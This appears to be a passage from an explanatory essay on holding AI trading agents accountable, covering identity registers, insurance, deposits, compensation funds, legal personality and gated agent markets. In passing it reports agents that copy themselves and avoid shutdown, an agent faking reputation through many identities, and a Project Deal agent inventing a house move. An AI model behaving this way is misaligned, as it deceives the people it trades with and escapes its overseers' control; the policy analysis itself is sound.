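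The register also lets government agencies ask the center to block an owner's credentials, and every service that checks them would then turn the owner's agents away. This could stop a fraud quickly, but it could also shut down a legitimate business. He et al. say it isn't settled which agencies may request a block or how an owner could appeal.

They think state-held identities are defensible only where courts can restrain the state and private companies threaten owners more than the state does. They don't say whether China meets those conditions. Without convincing evidence that it does, the system's privacy protection is best understood as protection from businesses.

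A national register also gives a country little control over foreign agents. Countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from one without them unless the request meets the first country's legal standards. They expect trade between agents to separate into two groups of countries, those with strong courts and those without. A shop in Paris might then have to turn away an honest agent from China, or accept it without being able to trace its owner.

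Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a similar gap at home. No provider has to approve each use, so no provider can insist on registration. Shops can refuse unregistered agents, but a dishonest owner will look for shops that don't. Refusal works best where agents need a service that is hard to replace, such as card payments. Payment companies that accept AP2's signed mandates could also require each agent to have a registered owner.

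False registration is harder to prevent. A fraudster could pay someone to pass the face check and then run agents in that person's name. China's system checks identity once per person, not once per agent, so one recruit could register any number of agents. He and colleagues expect a black market like those around other systems that require real names. A search would then lead to someone who had little to do with the fraud and probably couldn't cover the losses.

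Even honest registration may not identify which agent acted. In China's system, each registered agent normally has its own signing key, but helper agents it creates can share that key, so the records can't distinguish between them. If Z's agent had used such helpers, Ben could use the register to find company Z but not the helper that accepted 45°C. Srinivasan's proposed logs of every handoff would still be necessary.

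Registers can still be useful. Car number plates can be stolen or forged, but they still identify most drivers who cause accidents. They also work alongside compulsory insurance, because identifying a driver does little for the victim if the driver can't pay compensation.

### Insurance, deposits and compensation funds

The law could require deployers to insure against harm to others before letting their agents make deals, as many countries require of drivers. Britain has a related rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

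A similar rule would help Ben, because Z's insurer would pay him and then argue with X and Y about the rest. The rule would work better for ruined paintings than for bad bargains, because an insurer can check that a painting is damaged but would struggle to decide whether a bike should have sold for $65 instead of $38.

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons to be careful, depending on how the insurer sets the price. Suppose Z's agent causes one $90,000 loss a year on average, and a temperature limit costing $10,000 a year would halve the risk, saving $45,000 a year. If the insurer covers every loss and charges all storage companies the same price, Z gains nothing by paying for the limit. If Z has to bear 20% of each loss, the limit saves it $9,000 a year, which is less than the limit costs. At 25%, it saves Z $11,250, so the limit is worth buying. An insurer could also charge less to any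 company that has the limit, even before an accident happens.

Insurers could therefore act a little like regulators. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, an agent standard developed by a company that also arranges insurance for agents, already requires logs that let an investigator reconstruct a failure. But insurers look after their own costs, so they have no reason to demand a safeguard against losses that customers never notice.

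Shared models are a bigger problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. An insurer that covers them all should expect to pay about $1 million. If the failures are independent, its bill will almost never exceed $2 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance of a $100 million bill. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve when the model is shared. It might charge much more, refuse to cover such events or need the government to share the risk.

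Deposits could work even when nobody knows who owns an agent. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists deposits, insurance and reputation as possible incentives in open markets. The owner locks up some money before the agent can trade. If the agent cheats, the market uses the deposit to pay the victim.

The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an agent can gain $200 by cheating, and the market catches half of all cheats. A deposit above $400 would then make cheating unprofitable on average. But if the agent can cheat 100 buyers before the first one complains, it can take $20,000 and abandon the $400. The market should raise the deposit as the value of the agent's unfinished deals grows, or delay paying the agent. Large deposits would shut out small businesses, and a deposit small enough for them to afford would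 fall far short of a loss like Ben's.

Somebody must also decide whether the agent cheated. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly change, can hold a deposit and release it automatically, but Zhu, Li and colleagues stress that it can't verify whether information is true. It couldn't establish, for example, whether Ana's laptop had 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

A compensation fund could pay victims when every other source fails. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Insurers finance it and pass the cost on to drivers through premiums. A fund for agents could collect a small charge from providers and deployers. A charge of ten cents per purchase would raise $100,000 from a million purchases, enough to cover one loss like Ben's.

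| Arrangement | Who pays | What incentive to take care remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Deployers, and their customers through prices | Strong if careless companies pay more |
| Deposit | The agent's owner | Strong until the gain from cheating exceeds the deposit |
| Compensation fund | All contributing companies | Weak, unless the fund charges by risk or sues those at fault |

Careful companies would subsidise careless ones through a fund, so it should be a last resort. Although a fund would give companies only a weak incentive to be careful, it could still improve accountability if legislators gave it the power to investigate. A fund that handled hundreds of claims could discover that one model kept causing them and publish its findings, which an insurer might keep private.

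### The case for making agents answer

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for harm done by robots. It also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission didn't take up that idea, and by 2020 Parliament had turned against it.

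The case for giving an agent legal personality, meaning that it could own property and be sued, is stronger for an agent on the open internet than for a shopping app. An agent's owner might die or disappear while the agent goes on trading and earning money. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that might copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. In such cases, the original owner may be impossible to find or may have lost control long ago. If the agent had legal personality, a victim could at least claim the money it held.

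Holding an agent itself accountable would resemble how maritime law already treats ships. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is abroad and refuses to appear. The court can do this without deciding that the ship deserves punishment. *How to Count AIs* goes further and proposes a new kind of corporation through which agents could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits.

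Reputation could give agents something else to lose. If a market publishes how often each agent keeps its promises, a dishonest agent will lose business. This works only if the agent can't start again under a new name. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them recommend one another so that it looks popular and trustworthy. The market could ignore those recommendations if it knew that all the identities had the same owner. China's system can hide the shared owner from a market, and an owner whose agent has a bad reputation can register another.

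Cranefield and Oren ask what abilities an agent would need to take part in accountability, both by explaining its own actions and by demanding explanations from others. To explain itself, an agent would have to recognise when it owed someone an explanation and keep the information needed to give one. An agent seeking an explanation would have to know when to ask, judge the answer and decide what should change.

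Suppose X's agent learns that a storage unit has reached 45°C. It asks Y's agent why, and Y's agent shows it the message it received, which read only "climate control at 45". X's agent points out that the message gave no unit, and both agents start stating units in every request. This protects the next customer's paintings within minutes, while the companies' lawyers may need months just to exchange documents. Cranefield and Oren consider such learning one of the main purposes of accountability. They also think an agent may put more effort into a task if it expects to have to answer for it.

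An agent's explanation may be false. One agent in Project Deal, for example, invented a house move. Agents should check one another's explanations against signed records, and a person should be able to review any important change they agree on.

Reid and colleagues point out that an AI can't be sanctioned or held answerable as an employee can. Dismissal and lawsuits don't deter something that has no career and may exist for only a few minutes. They are right that punishment won't deter an agent, but a market can still limit the harm an agent does by suspending it or taking its deposit. Agents that explain themselves could be very useful to investigators and engineers, but they can't replace a person who has to explain why the company used such an agent at all.

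### The shield objection and company law

Legal personality could also protect the people who profit from an agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. Suppose an owner gives an agent $1,000 and legal personality. The agent earns $200,000 a year and passes it all to the owner. When it ruins paintings worth $90,000, Ben can claim only the $1,000. The owner would have an incentive to take risks, because Ben would bear most of the losses.

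The reply is that companies already work this way. A shareholder in a storage company doesn't normally have to pay its debts, however much the shares have earned. Societies accept this because it encourages investment, and they limit abuse with other rules. Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses. Directors can be personally liable for their own wrongdoing, and courts occasionally make owners pay if they used a company as a sham. The law could impose similar conditions on agents, such as minimum assets, compulsory insurance and limits on how much money owners can withdraw.

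A company acts through people, so a court can question its directors, ban them from running other companies or, for serious crimes, send them to prison. An agent with legal personality might have nobody behind it whom a court could question or punish. Legislators could require a named person to supervise it, but then an ordinary company could own the agent instead, and the new legal status would add very little.

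Legal personality therefore seems unnecessary for agents with a known owner. If legislators do introduce it, compensation should come first from the agent's assets, and the owner should be liable for the rest. Legal personality is more useful for agents that have no owner. Even then, a court would need some way to seize the agent's money, so a payment company or marketplace that holds it would have to cooperate.

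### Markets with a gate

It may be easier to decide which markets agents can enter than to trace every agent on the internet. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say people can choose whether to design an economy of agents or let it emerge by itself, and how permeable to make it, meaning how freely money and shocks pass between it and the human economy. They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by accident if nobody intervenes, and they argue for deliberate design so that people can steer these markets and contain their failures.

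Suppose agents buy computing time and data from one another with credits, and a faulty agent starts a chain of trades that wipes out a million credits. If anyone can exchange credits for dollars instantly, the losses could reach people's bank accounts within minutes. If the market allows only 10,000 credits to be exchanged each day without a review, people have time to find the fault and reverse the trades. The limit works like a trading halt on a stock exchange, except that it applies to exchanges between credits and dollars rather than to trades between agents.

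This suits services that agents sell to other agents. It suits Ana less well, because the laptop she wants has to leave the market. Complete separation would also remove most of the reasons for having agents trade. The practical aim is a border that usually stays open but that someone can close.

Design could also limit inequality between users. Reid and colleagues draw on related work by Tomašev to warn of a loop in which better agents earn more money, buy more computing power and become better still. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving each user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources. Ana's agent could then compete with a richer person's for a popular appointment. A better model might still bid more cleverly with the same budget, as the stronger agents in Project Deal did.

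A gate would also let its operator admit only agents with a registered owner, insurance and signed logs, and expel those that broke the rules. In Reid and colleagues' terms, agents that would otherwise meet on the open internet would move into a market with shared rules. The operator would become very powerful, so it would need oversight of its own. It would also have to compete with markets that don't have these requirements. Honest users might accept the extra cost if the operator promised to compensate them when a deal went wrong and the other markets didn't.
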